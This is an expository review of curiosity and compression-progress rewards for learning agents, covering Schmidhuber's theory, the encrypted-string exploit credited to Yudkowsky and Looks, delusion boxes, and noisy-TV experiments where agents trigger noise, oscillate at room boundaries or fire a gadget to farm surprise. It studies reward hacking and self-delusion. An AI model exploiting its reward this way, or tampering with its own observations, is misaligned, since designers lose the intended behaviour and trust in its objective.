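Schmidhuber's first curious agent, from 1990, relied on the assumption that a predictor will improve wherever its error is high, which he later called optimistic. His 1991 design added a model that learned to forecast how much the predictor would change. A noisy screen gave the predictor wildly varying targets, but they hardly changed its parameters in the long run. The added model could learn this, and the agent then expected little reward from the screen.

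A 1997 version turned curiosity into a betting game between two modules. Either module could propose an experiment, written as a small program, and bet on the result. The other could decline or bet against it. If it took the bet, the system ran the experiment and the loser paid the winner, so a module could profit only by knowing something its opponent did not.

*Driven by Compression Progress* puts these designs into a common form. If $C(p, h)$ is the number of bits that the agent's compression program, or compressor, $p$ needs to encode its stored history $h$, the reward is

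$$r = C(p_{\text{old}}, h) - C(p_{\text{new}}, h)$$

Schmidhuber illustrates the formula with two extreme cases in which an agent earns no reward. If the agent always stays in the dark, its history compresses to almost nothing and cannot be compressed further, and if it sits in front of white noise, its history can never be compressed at all.

Suppose instead that an agent records how far a ball has fallen at 1,000 different moments, using 20 bits for each distance. At first the compressor stores the whole table in 20,000 bits. Once it discovers that the distance grows with the square of the time, it needs to store only the rule, which takes perhaps 100 bits, and the small measurement errors, at 4 bits each. The table shrinks to 4,100 bits, and the agent earns a reward of 15,900, the number of bits saved. The errors are noise, so the compressor can never eliminate them.

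Schmidhuber uses this idea to distinguish beauty from interest. An observation is beautiful to an observer who can encode it in few bits, and interesting while the number of bits the observer needs is still decreasing. Once the agent has fully learned the rule for falling bodies, the table is still beautiful but no longer interesting.

Schmidhuber claims that the drive that leads physicists to devise experiments also underlies art and humour. Listeners choosing a song should avoid one they have just heard ten times or one whose rhythm and tonality are completely unfamiliar. They will get most from a song in which they can quickly pick up a new pattern. A comedian joins familiar ideas in a way that makes the whole shorter to describe than its parts. In his view, the main difference between science and art is that a scientist writes the new regularity down, while someone looking at a painting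 may feel the progress without knowing which memories became simpler. Schmidhuber also recalls learning to juggle three balls as an adult and noticing in the mirror that he grinned whenever he improved.

He admits that this evidence is anecdotal. To test the theory, he suggests asking people to predict sequences with hidden patterns and to rate their enjoyment as they go. If he is right, enjoyment should peak when their predictions improve fastest and disappear once the predictions are perfect.

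### Forgetting and relearning

Like the information-seeker that resets its beliefs, an agent that wants more progress might try forgetting something and learning it again. Suppose its loss on a fixed set of data falls from 5 to 2, rises back to 5 when it forgets, and falls to 2 again. The rewards are 3, −3 and 3, which add up to 3. The agent would have earned as much by learning once and stopping. Over any number of cycles the intermediate losses cancel:

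$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} (L_{k-1} - L_k) = L_0 - L_n$$

If later rewards are discounted, the cycle lowers the agent's total reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the three rewards add up to 3 − 2.7 + 2.43 = 2.73, which is less than the 3 from the first reward alone.

The result changes if the designer clips negative progress to zero, perhaps to avoid punishing the agent for a temporary setback. The rewards are then 3, 0 and 3, for a total of 6, and every further cycle adds another 3. Schmidhuber calls the plain difference the most obvious measure of progress, but his framework allows any function of the two costs, including this one.

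Clipping also weakens the protection against noise. As a model trains on unpredictable data, its loss may drift back and forth between 5.0 and 5.1. With clipping, the agent collects a reward of 0.1 every time the loss falls from 5.1 to 5.0, whereas without it the total reward from these fluctuations could never exceed 0.1.

Schmidhuber's procedure for computing the reward has a less obvious gap. Each round of learning starts by measuring the old compressor again and ends by measuring the new one. If something damages the compressor between rounds, the procedure does not count the loss. For example, if the next round starts at 5 and ends at 2, the agent still receives a reward of 3. Schmidhuber's controller can observe the compressor but cannot edit it, so the gap matters only for an agent that can change its own code. Keeping an undamaged copy of the compressor for the comparison would close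 the gap.

Even if the agent's losses are counted as fully as its gains, the two cancel only if the data stay the same, and an agent's history keeps growing. Suppose the agent has learned a rule that shortens the encoding of one batch of data from length 5 to length 2, and a second batch of the same kind is coming. If the agent remembers the rule, it encodes the second batch at length 2 from the start and gets no reward for it. If it forgets the rule first, it loses 3, but both batches then have length 5, and relearning the rule shortens their total length from 10 to 4. That gains the agent 6, so forgetting leaves it 3 better off. It would do equally well by not learning the rule until both batches had arrived.

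A short calculation gives the general form. Let $c_k$ be the number of bits that the $k$-th batch adds to the history when it arrives, before the compressor has learned from it. Starting from an empty history, the agent's total reward after $n$ batches is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} c_k \;-\; C(p_n, h_n)$$

This is the number of bits needed to encode all the data as they arrived, minus the number needed to encode them at the end. The agent earns nothing from noise because noise still takes many bits to encode at the end, and nothing from darkness because darkness took few bits from the start. The formula also implies that if the compressor never needs more bits than the raw data contain, the agent cannot earn more than one bit of progress for each bit it observes.

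Forgetting is a poor way to make new data harder to compress, because it makes the old data harder to compress too. An agent would do better to find data that it cannot compress at first but that are explained later.

### Encrypted strings

In October 2009 Schmidhuber presented his theory at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of artificial intelligence. The New Atlantis (2009) live-blogged the talk under the title "Compression Progress: The Algorithmic Principle Behind Curiosity, Creativity, Art, Science, Music, Humor". Yudkowsky recalled in a 2016 talk at Stanford, transcribed in MIRI's *AI Alignment*, that he was in the audience and objected during the questions. He told Schmidhuber that science does improve compression, but that the way to maximize this utility function is to build a machine that "encrypts streams of 1s and 0s using a cryptographic key" and then reveals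 the key.

Looks (2010) also describes nearly the same exploit in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, using a pseudorandom generator instead of a cipher. He credits it to Steve Rayhawk, who suggested it to him in 2009.

Suppose the machine draws a random 128-bit key, uses it to encrypt a million bytes of 1s, and displays the result. Without the key, the string looks random, so the compressor has to store all 8 million bits. Then the machine displays the key. The compressor can now replace the string with an instruction to encrypt a million bytes of 1s under that key. It needs a copy of the encryption program for this, which might take 10,000 bits, but it can use the same copy for every later string.

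| Cost of string and key together | First string | Each later string |
|---|---|---|
| Before the compressor uses the key | 8,000,128 bits | 8,000,128 bits |
| After | 10,128 bits | 128 bits |
| Compression progress | 7,990,000 bits | 8,000,000 bits |

The agent makes 8,000,000 bits of progress on each later string for 8,000,128 bits observed, which is 99.998% of the limit. Yudkowsky's claim about the maximum is therefore very nearly exact, because nothing else the agent could observe would give it noticeably more progress per bit. The table of falling distances reached about 80% of the limit, and only once. Schmidhuber estimates that a human brain could store a lifetime of sensory input at about 100,000 bits per second. At that rate, an agent would get through a string in 80 seconds.

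If the agent builds the machine as a physical object, the machine is a novelty source. But a delusion box could run the same program and put the strings directly into the agent's observations, which would be self-delusion in the strict sense. An agent rewarded for learning progress would want this box rather than Hibbard's perfectly random one or the constant display that suits a prediction-seeker.

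Yudkowsky used the example to illustrate a wider point he calls unforeseen instantiation. A designer who proposes a utility function thinks of a few attractive ways to score well on it, such as science and art. But a program that searches more possibilities may find a higher-scoring one that the designer would never have considered.

### What the exploit requires

The key has to come last, and the agent must not know it in advance, just as it must not know the seed of a pseudorandom box. The agent therefore has to let the machine draw the key and keep it hidden for a while.

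The agent also needs limited computing power. A compressor without limits could find the key by trying all $2^{128}$ possibilities soon after the first 128 bits had arrived. It could then compress the whole string to little more than the length of the key, so seeing the key later would save no further bits. Looks makes this argument for any compressor whose performance is measured only by the length of its program, not by the program's running time.

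However, a compressor that immediately finds the shortest encoding of every history can never improve, so its progress is zero on the encrypted string, the table of falling distances, and everything else. Because it earns no reward for progress, such an agent avoids the exploit but also has no reason to do science. Schmidhuber intended his reward for observers with limited computing power, and Looks concludes that the exploit works on exactly those agents.

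Schmidhuber also offers a measure that adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program, so halving the time counts as much as shortening the program by one bit. Looks considers a string of $2^n$ bits made from an $n$-bit seed. Generating a string that long takes almost as much time as searching for the seed, so learning the seed saves only about $\log n$ bits, or 7 bits for $n = 128$.

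The million-byte string is much shorter, and revealing its key saves more. If testing one key takes $2^7$ steps, searching for the key takes $2^{135}$ steps and adds 135 bits to the total. Decrypting with a known key takes about $2^{23}$ steps and adds 23 bits. In both cases the compressor also has to store about 128 bits, either the key itself or enough of the string to identify it. Revealing the key therefore saves 112 bits, a tiny fraction of the 8 million in the earlier calculation.

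An agent that built the machine would know that this short encoding exists, even though it could not carry out the search. It would still be rewarded when the key arrived, because Schmidhuber's procedure measures a compressor by running it on the stored history, and no real computer could finish $2^{135}$ steps. Until then, a practical agent would need 8 million bits to encode the string.

A compressor can also be too weak for the exploit. Schmidhuber points out that the digits of π look random to any simple statistical learner, although a short program computes them all. Similarly, a neural network that picks up statistical patterns might be given the key but still be unable to decrypt the string, which would remain noise to it. Yudkowsky's machine suits an agent that can run a cipher but cannot break one. A less capable agent would need an easier puzzle, such as a repeating pattern that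 takes it a few minutes to learn and changes as soon as it has.

Whether the agent can repeat the trick depends on what counts as the compressor. If the compressor is a particular encoding of the agent's history, it includes the keys, and every new key improves it. This reading fits the formula in which $C$ is the length of a program that reproduces the whole history. But the compressor could also be a general method, with a rule such as "look for a key and try it on earlier strings". Once the agent has learned that rule, it can already shorten any history that contains both a string and its key. A second key doesn't improve the method, so the agent gets no reward for the second string.

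Under the second reading, the exploit would stop working after one round, at least for this kind of puzzle, but much ordinary research would also go unrewarded. An astronomer who uses a familiar method to work out a new comet's orbit learns about the comet but does not improve the method. Neither Looks nor Schmidhuber discusses this choice.

### Schmidhuber's side

Schmidhuber does not seem to have published a direct reply, and Looks, who thanks him for helpful discussion, does not report one. *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (Schmidhuber, 2010) repeats the claim that the theory explains many essential aspects of intelligence, including science, art, music and humour.

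More recently, Schmidhuber and Herrmann's *Position* defines interestingness as the compression progress that an observer can expect from further engagement. This definition concerns future progress, but it does not exclude the encrypted strings. An agent that expected to see the key in 80 seconds would have to count the string as extremely interesting, even though the same string would be boring if no key were coming.

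A better defence is that Schmidhuber did not present curiosity as an agent's only goal in the 2008 paper. He writes that many systems exist to solve problems set from outside, and he adds the curiosity reward to an external one. The curiosity reward is meant to save an agent computing time when external rewards are rare. He also says that he is ignoring the possibility that curiosity might do harm and "kill the cat". Yudkowsky remembers the talk as proposing the only utility function an advanced AI would need, but Schmidhuber claims less than that in the paper.

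Still, an external reward helps only if it outweighs the curiosity reward. While the machine runs, the agent makes learning progress at nearly the highest possible rate, so a designer would have to cap the curiosity reward or give it a very small weight.

Schmidhuber's case for the reward assumes that, in realistic environments, a better explanation of the past can only help an agent predict the future. This is reasonable for falling bodies but false for the machine, because the key that explains one string doesn't help the agent predict the next.

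The formula does not account for this difference, and in one respect it favours the key. Suppose the agent records a second table of 1,000 falling distances. Because it already knows the law, the table takes 4,000 bits both on arrival and at the end, so the agent earns no reward. A law that keeps working therefore reduces what the agent can earn from later data. If a key works only once, the next string initially takes as many bits as the last one did, so the agent can earn reward again by finding a new key. An agent that maximises compression progress thus has a reason to prefer knowledge that does not carry over, which is the opposite of what a scientist looks for in a theory.

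The 1997 betting game may be harder to exploit than the later formula, although Schmidhuber does not make this argument. One module's winnings are the other's losses, so the two cannot use a machine to increase their combined reward. A module that secretly had the key could win a bet about the next symbol, but its opponent can decline and should learn to refuse bets on such strings. If neither module has the key, neither can expect to win. This protection depends on the opponent learning to refuse quickly enough.

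### Do the puzzles resemble anything people value?

Looks thought that most people would find the encrypted strings very uninteresting, and he took this as evidence that Schmidhuber's theory does not describe human curiosity. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because nobody can decrypt a million bytes in their head. A person who is shown the string and then the key makes no compression progress, so the theory predicts that they will be bored. The theory could be right about humans and still be a bad design for an artificial agent, which may be able to do the decryption.

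Some puzzles people enjoy have a similar structure. A detective story presents clues that don't seem to fit together, then supplies the fact that explains them. But readers also care about the characters and their motives, and the number of bits saved is a poor measure of how good the story is.

An online discussion, *Complexity based moral values*, mentions encrypted volumes of Shakespeare, which nobody could in practice tell from random numbers. Suppose the machine encrypts a million characters of Shakespeare instead of a million bytes of 1s, and the agent's compressor needs 2 bits per character for ordinary English. When the key appears, the compressed length falls from 8 million bits to 2 million, so the agent earns a reward of 6 million, compared with 8 million for the string of 1s. The agent gains more from uncovering a message that contains less information, so given a choice it would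 encrypt the 1s rather than Shakespeare.

The New Atlantis's blogger had doubts about art even without the encryption machine. He wrote that someone might use fractals to explain the appeal of Jackson Pollock's painting *Autumn Rhythm*, but that viewers admire the painting itself and not the simple equations behind it. Schmidhuber would answer that viewers can sense a regularity without being able to state it. He reports that people who understand the pattern of circles behind one of his drawings tend to appreciate it more. But he gives no figures, and he constructed the drawing to have a short description.

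Yudkowsky agrees with Schmidhuber that people seek novelty for its own sake. He argues in *In Praise of Boredom* that evolution may have given people this taste because it made them explore, but that they now value a steady supply of moderately new experiences as an end in itself. He warns against assuming that every rational agent would share it. In a LessWrong thread about his 2011 paper *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, a commenter objected that any efficient agent will stop repeating itself while it still has much to explore. The commenter saw no reason why this purely practical boredom should lead to a worthless future.

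The compression-progress agent is an awkward case for both of them. It values novelty for its own sake, and each string stops being rewarding once the agent has decoded it. But the machine can then supply another string, so the agent stays there.

As a remedy, Looks proposes weighting compression progress by the importance of the data. Encrypted strings would get a weight of zero, while the contents of books and pictures of faces would get more. He concedes that this is less elegant than the original principle but thinks it may be more practical. But someone has to choose the weights, and the agent will look for whatever earns the most reward under them. If pictures of faces count, it could build a machine that scrambles simple drawings of faces and then restores them.

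Yudkowsky expected simple principles to need this kind of repair. *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), the short version of his paper, argues that a safe design has to learn human values in detail. Schmidhuber, Looks and Kristinn Thórisson edited the volume it appeared in.

Looks also thinks that the theory leaves out how people deal with time. Experiments suggest that people discount a reward $r$ that is $t$ steps away to roughly $r/(1+t)$, which makes their choices inconsistent. Offered 5 now or 10 in two steps, they take the 5, because the 10 is worth only 3.3 to them. If both rewards are ten steps further away, they are worth 0.45 and 0.77, so the same people prefer to wait for the 10. Someone who discounts this way will rush through a work of art and spoil it, even if going slower would reveal more. Looks suggests that people find a work most rewarding when it keeps them from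 using up its discoveries too quickly.

The hardest case is pure mathematics, where people do invent their own puzzles and many consider the results valuable. Schmidhuber counts mathematicians among those driven by compression progress and sees no need for any further source of value. Looks replies that mathematics and music are grounded in bodily experience, and that only this grounding makes their patterns worth compressing. Another possible reply is that a good theorem helps to solve other problems, while a key decrypts only one string. If that is why the theorem is valuable, an agent's reward would need to measure how well its discoveries work on data it has not yet seen, including data from outside its own machine.

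## What do trained agents do with a noisy screen and a remote control?

Schmidhuber gave up prediction error as a reward in 1991 because it draws an agent to noise, but deep learning researchers revived it. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, mentioned his remedy of rewarding learning progress but knew of no computationally feasible way to measure it. They kept prediction error and tried to filter out noise by choosing which aspects of an image the agent has to predict. Their filter can in principle remove a screen that changes by itself, but it lets through one that changes when the agent presses a button. Researchers have built several tests around that weakness.

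### From image to reward

The agents in Burda and colleagues' study show how such a system works. At each step the agent receives the last four greyscale images, each 84 pixels square, which makes 28,224 numbers. A neural network called the encoder condenses them into 512 numbers, the features. A second network, the forward model, takes the current observation and the agent's action and predicts the features of the next observation. When that observation arrives, the reward is the squared distance between the predicted features and the actual ones:

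$$r_t = \lVert f(x_t, a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

Here $x_t$ is the observation, $a_t$ the action, $\phi$ the encoder and $f$ the forward model. Another network, the policy, chooses the actions. PPO, a standard training algorithm, adjusts the policy in small steps, making actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected. The forward model learns from the same observations, and its errors shrink in places the agent visits often. Those places stop giving reward, so the agent goes elsewhere.

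A noisy screen interrupts this cycle. As Bhaskara and Wang (2026) explain in *Curiosity-Critic*, a forward model that minimises squared error ends up predicting the average of everything that might come next. Suppose a screen shows one of four pictures at random, and the features represent each picture by four numbers, with a 1 in the picture's own place and 0 in the others. The best prediction is 1/4 in every place, and the squared error is

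$$\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^2 + 3\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^2 = 0.75$$

whichever picture appears. More training cannot reduce this error, whereas a corridor that the forward model has learned pays almost nothing. The screen therefore becomes more attractive, relative to everything else, as the agent gets to know its surroundings.

### Which features to predict

The simplest choice is to predict pixels. Pathak and colleagues describe an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. It will never predict where each leaf goes, so its error stays high and it keeps watching, although the leaves have no effect on it. Burda and colleagues found that pixel-predicting agents did badly in every environment they tested, probably because small, irrelevant details dominated the error.

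Another option is to give the encoder random weights and never train it. Different images still produce different features, and the features for a given image stay the same while the forward model learns to predict them. But a random encoder does not separate what matters from what does not, so static on a screen changes the features just as a new room would.

Pathak and colleagues instead trained the encoder on a separate task. Given the features of two successive images, a network $g$ has to infer the action the agent took between them:

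$$\hat{a}_t = g\big(\phi(x_t), \phi(x_{t+1})\big)$$

If everything in view has shifted to the right, for instance, the agent probably turned left. To infer this, the encoder has to track walls and doorways, but it can ignore the leaves. Researchers call the encoder's outputs inverse-dynamics features, because the network works backwards from the outcome to the action. Pathak and colleagues combined these features with a forward model in their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM).

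The filter may leave out things that affect the agent but that it cannot control, such as a car with another driver. Pathak and colleagues wanted the features to include such things, but the training task rewards the encoder only for information that helps identify the agent's own action, and another driver's car may not help. Burda and colleagues list this as a possible drawback.

Random and inverse-dynamics features performed similarly in the comparison, with inverse-dynamics features doing better in 55% of the Atari games. The clearest difference appeared in *Super Mario Bros.*, where agents practised on one level and then moved to another. Both kinds of agents benefited from the practice when the new level looked similar, but only those with inverse-dynamics features benefited when the colours changed from day to night.

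### Why the button gets past the filter

Suppose an agent facing the screen with four pictures can move, stand still or press a button. If the picture changes at random at every step, regardless of what the agent does, it carries no information about the agent's actions. The encoder can therefore leave it out, and the forward model then does not have to predict anything random.

Suppose the picture changes only when the agent presses the button. Pressing the button and standing still look the same except for the picture, so the picture is the only clue to which of the two actions the agent took. The encoder processes each image separately, so it cannot just record that something changed. It has to give different pictures different features so that $g$ can compare them. The forward model must then predict these features, given that the agent pressed the button but not which picture will follow.

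The table shows the prediction error per step in this example after the forward model has learned all it can. We assume that features which represent the picture use the four numbers described above.

| | Random features | Inverse-dynamics features |
|---|---|---|
| Picture changes by itself | 0.75 | 0 |
| Picture changes on the button, agent presses it | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Picture changes on the button, agent leaves it alone | 0 | 0 |

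Inverse-dynamics features select for what the agent can influence, even if the agent can't learn to predict it. An agent with these features and a remote control can change the channel but can't learn to predict what will appear, so it gets the full reward for every press.

The zero in the table is an ideal, even for a screen that changes by itself. As Pathak and colleagues point out, the encoder has no incentive to represent the static. But some static may still get into the features, since it does not make the action harder to infer. Burda and colleagues claim only that the features should "in principle" ignore "certain kinds of noise".

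The pictures do not have to be truly random to cause this problem. Burda and colleagues note that a poor learning algorithm, too simple a model or an incomplete view of the world can also cause it. If four channels repeated in a fixed order, the forward model would soon learn it. But a long pseudorandom order would have the same effect on this agent as a truly random one, as it would on the limited agents with a delusion box.

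### The maze with a television

Burda and colleagues did not notice agents getting stuck on noise in their games, so they built an environment to provoke it, starting with a simulated maze of nine rooms. The agent begins in the room farthest from the goal and can move forward, turn 15 degrees to either side or do nothing. It receives 1 point for reaching the goal and nothing before that.

In a maze without noise, agents trained on the goal reward alone did not find the goal in any trial, so they had no reward to learn from. When Burda and colleagues added prediction error to the reward, the agents typically learned to reach the goal every time, with either random or inverse-dynamics features.

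Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. They trained agents with each kind of feature and compared the goal reward they earned over training with the results from the maze without a television. They report that the television "drastically slows down learning" for both kinds, but that with enough training the agents sometimes learn to reach the goal consistently.

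Later descriptions of this experiment are often more dramatic. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues, 2018) summarises it as follows: "Instead of moving, the agent learns to switch channels forever." The published results do not support "forever", because an agent that consistently reaches the goal is not spending all its time on the television. "Sometimes" implies that other agents had not managed this by the end of training, and some of them may well have been changing channels. But the curves show goal reward, not time spent at the television, so we cannot tell from them what the unsuccessful agents were doing. Burda and colleagues also give no figures for how much slower the learning was or how many agents recovered, and their curves average only three runs unless they state otherwise.

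The goal reward may explain why some agents left the television, although Burda and colleagues do not discuss the reason. Suppose each change of channel is worth 0.005 points and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99. Changing channels forever is then worth 0.005/(1 − 0.99) = 0.5 points, while reaching the goal on the fiftieth step is worth 0.99⁴⁹, or about 0.61, so an agent that knows where the goal is will leave. If each change is worth 0.01 points, changing channels forever is worth 1 point and the agent will stay. Whether the agent leaves therefore depends on how heavily the designer weights curiosity.

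The outcome also depends on whether the agent ever finds the goal, and the television does most of its harm by making that less likely. Curiosity is meant to lead the agent through the other rooms, but the television makes it a reason to stay in one. PPO keeps some randomness in the agent's choices, so an agent that mostly changes channels will occasionally leave, but it may need many attempts to get through nine rooms.

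The entropy-seeking agents in Aslanides's "Hooked on noise" maze had no goal reward, and they stopped exploring altogether. Agents in both experiments had an incentive to watch the noise, but in Burda and colleagues' maze a goal reward competed with it.

### A screen the agent cannot look away from

Savinov and colleagues tested ICM with several kinds of noise and reported scores for each. Their agents had two simulated minutes to reach a goal in a randomly generated maze as many times as they could. Each visit earned 10 points and moved the agent to a new random place. In the harder of the task's two versions, the agent never started in the same room as the goal.

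The noise appeared on a screen that always covered the lower right quarter of the agent's view. In some conditions, pressing a button replaced the picture with one drawn at random from a set of 3, 10 or 30 animal images. In another, the screen showed static that changed at every step whatever the agent did. In the last, the static changed only when the agent pressed the button. The table gives average scores over 30 runs for a plain PPO agent, which is rewarded only for reaching the goal, and for a PPO agent that also receives ICM's curiosity reward.

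| Screen | Easier maze, plain | Easier maze, curious | Harder maze, plain | Harder maze, curious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 23.8 | 8.6 | 11.2 |
| Button, 3 images | 11.5 | 10.0 | 6.5 | 3.8 |
| Button, 10 images | 10.9 | 10.5 | 8.3 | 4.7 |
| Button, 30 images | 8.5 | 6.9 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Static, changes by itself | 11.6 | 7.7 | 8.7 | 6.0 |
| Static, changes on button | 9.8 | 7.6 | 6.1 | 5.7 |

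Attraction to noise may explain only part of the drop in the curious agent's score, which fell from 23.8 to 7.6 points in the easier maze when the agent could trigger static. The plain agent gets no reward for surprise, so noise could not have attracted it, but it also lost more than half its score there. The screen hid part of the maze and filled a quarter of every image with irrelevant input. Savinov and colleagues also trained a reference agent with a bonus for covering new ground, computed from its true position. The images can't affect that bonus, but this agent's score in the easier maze still fell from 56.7 to about 38.

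The gap between the curious agent and the plain one in the same condition is a fairer measure of what curiosity contributed. In the harder maze, where this gap is clearest, curiosity raised the average score from 8.6 to 11.2 when there was no screen, but lowered it in every condition with a screen. The curious agent scored 2.7 points below the plain one when the static changed by itself, a gap more than six times the standard error, but only 0.4 points below when the button changed the static, which could be chance.

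This does not fit well with the argument about the filter. Inverse-dynamics features should remove static that changes by itself, so the curious agent should have coped better with it than with static it could trigger. But it scored almost the same with both in both mazes, and its gap to the plain agent was larger for the static it could not influence. Some static may have got into the features. The test design may also be responsible, since the agent could not look away from the screen. Static that is always in view adds a similar amount to the reward for every action, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer one. But the amount fluctuates, and the fluctuations could mask the smaller reward for entering a new room.

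The scores are also limited as evidence about remote controls because they count visits to the goal, and Savinov and colleagues do not report how often the agents pressed the button. They chose the weight of the curiosity reward in the easier maze without a screen and kept it for all the other conditions, so a smaller weight might have done less harm. The number of images made no consistent difference, as expected from the squared error, which is 0.67 for 3 images and 0.97 for 30 with the coding used in the four-picture example. Their own method, which rewards observations that are many steps away from anything in the agent's memory, scored higher than both agents in every noise condition.

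### Later tests

In *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) measured exploration by counting the different states an agent visited. Their agents explored a small grid world of four or six rooms. One action did nothing but fill about half of the next observation with random values. When this action was unavailable, an agent that sought prediction error visited more states than an agent without curiosity. Adding the action sharply reduced the number of states the curious agent visited.

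Mavor-Parker and colleagues also gave agents in *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders* a noise action that replaced the next frame of the game with unrelated photographs. These agents trained on curiosity alone, so points in the game gave them no incentive to stop triggering the noise. Inverse-dynamics features, which had worked well in the unmodified games, did not protect the agents from noise they could trigger.

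In *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), Hou, An and Du repeated this kind of test. In one experiment, the agent drives a car in a valley and observes only the car's position and speed. The researchers divided the possible combinations of position and speed into 100 cells and counted how many the agent reached. In the noisy version, they gave the agent an extra control. Whenever the agent set this control above zero, the car froze and the agent received random numbers in place of the car's position and speed.

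An agent with inverse-dynamics features reached 90.9% of the cells on average over five runs without the extra control, and 12.8% with it. Its coverage was the second highest of the seven methods compared without noise and the lowest with noise.

Part of this drop may have nothing to do with curiosity. An agent that moved the extra control at random would set it above zero about half the time, freezing the car for about half of its steps. The comparison does not include an agent without curiosity, so it doesn't show how large this effect is. Still, the least affected method lost only 12% of its coverage, so an agent could learn to leave the control alone.

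Another experiment in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* compares noise the agent triggers with noise it does not. In a maze of three rooms, either one wall of the middle room displayed static, or standing still replaced the agent's whole view with a random photograph. All the older methods explored less with noise than without it, and the photographs did the most harm. This fits the theory that noise is harder to resist when the agent controls it, but the photographs also fill the whole view and are available everywhere, while the static covers one wall of one room. Savinov and colleagues compared two more similar kinds of static, and letting the agent trigger it with a button made hardly any difference. It is clear why a button defeats inverse-dynamics features, but these experiments do not establish how much worse it makes the problem.

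The weakness also appears without a button or images. Bhaskara and Wang tested agents in a grid world where some transitions are learnable and others are pure noise. They gave every agent the same type of world model and changed only the reward. Agents rewarded for raw prediction error learned more slowly and ended with a less accurate model than agents whose reward subtracted an estimate of the noise from that error.

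Designers continue to reward agents for prediction error. *Learning to See through Action* (2026) calculates a robot's curiosity from the errors of its vision and world models. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), a paper about agents built on language models, still describes the noisy TV as a well-known problem for such rewards.

### Is a remote control a delusion box?

The agent's camera in Burda and colleagues' maze correctly records what the television shows, so the television is not a delusion box. The experiment tests whether an agent will choose a noise source over exploration, but it can't test whether an agent would interfere with its own sensors, because none of the available actions does that.

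Savinov and colleagues' screen is closer to the border. It permanently covers a quarter of the agent's view, and what appears there does not depend on the maze.

Some of the later tests give the agent a very limited delusion box, although researchers call these noisy TVs as well. When an action replaces the whole view with a photograph, or the car's position and speed with random numbers, the agent's observation no longer depends on the inner environment. The box is limited because it can run only one program and stops when the agent chooses another action. Hibbard excluded this program from Ring and Orseau's result because it produces observations at random. The poor coverage of the agent in the valley is consistent with a surprise-seeker using such a box.

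A random picture gives the agent the same reward whether it comes from a television in the room or from a delusion box that tampers with its camera, because the prediction error is the same.

Ring and Orseau's claim about the knowledge-seeker concerns a box whose output the agent can predict. To test its counterpart in deep learning, researchers would have to give the agent a button that makes its view constant, and none of these experiments included one. Under the formula, a curious agent should press such a button a few times and then leave it alone.

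## Have trained agents manufactured surprise without being given a screen?

Curious agents have found or produced unpredictable observations using only a game's ordinary controls, in games where nobody had added a noisy screen or any other lure. Researchers usually noticed the behaviour by watching recordings, and the evidence ranges from remarks about what an agent often did to measurements over 30 training runs. None of these agents interfered with its own sensors.

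### Chance that the game already contained

In the Atari game *Bank Heist*, the player drives a car through mazes and robs banks. The car can leave a maze through the side of the screen, and each time it leaves or enters, the game puts the banks in new random places. In *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022) describe published gameplay videos, which they credit to Pathak and colleagues, of an agent that kept driving out of the maze and back in while dropping dynamite. The agent used inverse-dynamics features and was trained on prediction error alone. Its model could not predict where the banks would appear or when the dynamite would explode. The maze exit, an ordinary part of the game, worked like the button on a remote control.

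Mavor-Parker and colleagues trained agents of this kind with five random seeds and measured the average number of pixels the car covered per episode. The agents explored at first and then fell into the trap. When the researchers kept the features but subtracted an estimate of the noise from the reward, the agents avoided it. This is good evidence that the reward for noise caused the behaviour, but it does not separate the effect of the banks from that of the dynamite. Doing so would require a version of the game with fixed banks.

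The coverage measure also has a weakness, because a car covers more pixels in a longer episode. One of Mavor-Parker and colleagues' other agents never robbed a bank, so the police left it alone and its episodes became extremely long. Some of the differences in coverage between agents may therefore reflect how long they survived. Most of the other agent types seemed unaffected by the trap, but they did not explore especially well.

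OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* reports that the researchers considered noise a concern in theory, but expected curiosity to lead the agent to new rooms and objects in *Montezuma's Revenge* because the game is largely deterministic. However, they trained their agents with "sticky actions", where the game sometimes ignores the agent's choice and repeats its previous action. This is a common precaution against agents that memorise a fixed series of moves.

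*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent rewarded both for game points and for errors in predicting the next observation. As a precaution against memorized action sequences, the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of the one it chose. By the end of training, the agent was moving back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary, the random repeats kept the model from predicting whether one more step would take the agent across.

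Sticky actions can occur anywhere, so it may seem strange that the agent preferred the boundary. Suppose a step has two possible results, the second with probability $p$, and the squared distance between their features is $D$. Since the model predicts the average result, its expected error is

$$p(1-p)\,D$$

In the middle of a room, the two results are pictures that differ by a few pixels in the player's figure, so $D$ might be 0.1. At the boundary, they are pictures of different rooms, and $D$ might be 10. With $p = 1/4$, the expected error is about 0.02 in the middle and 1.9 at the boundary. The agent cannot increase the chance that an action sticks, but it can increase the expected error by going where a stuck action changes the result most.

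This counters an argument that Mavor-Parker and colleagues make in passing, that an agent cannot trap itself with sticky actions because the randomness does not depend on its policy. Although the policy does not affect how often actions stick, it does affect what happens when they do.

The curious agent finished with an average of 400 points in *Montezuma's Revenge*, while an agent trained without curiosity scored 2,497. Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour in two other games, *Private Eye* and *Pitfall!*. They measured the scores but identified the oscillation by examining what the agents did, and they do not say in how many runs it occurred.

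### Shots at a wall

Savinov and colleagues saw agents produce unpredictable events themselves. Their mazes ran in DMLab, a three-dimensional simulator whose standard controls include eight ways of moving or turning and one that fires a laser-like gadget. Firing the gadget did not help agents find the goal, but in recordings from the harder mazes, agents with ICM's curiosity reward fired it until they ran out of ammunition. Savinov and colleagues had not chosen the controls to cause this behavior.

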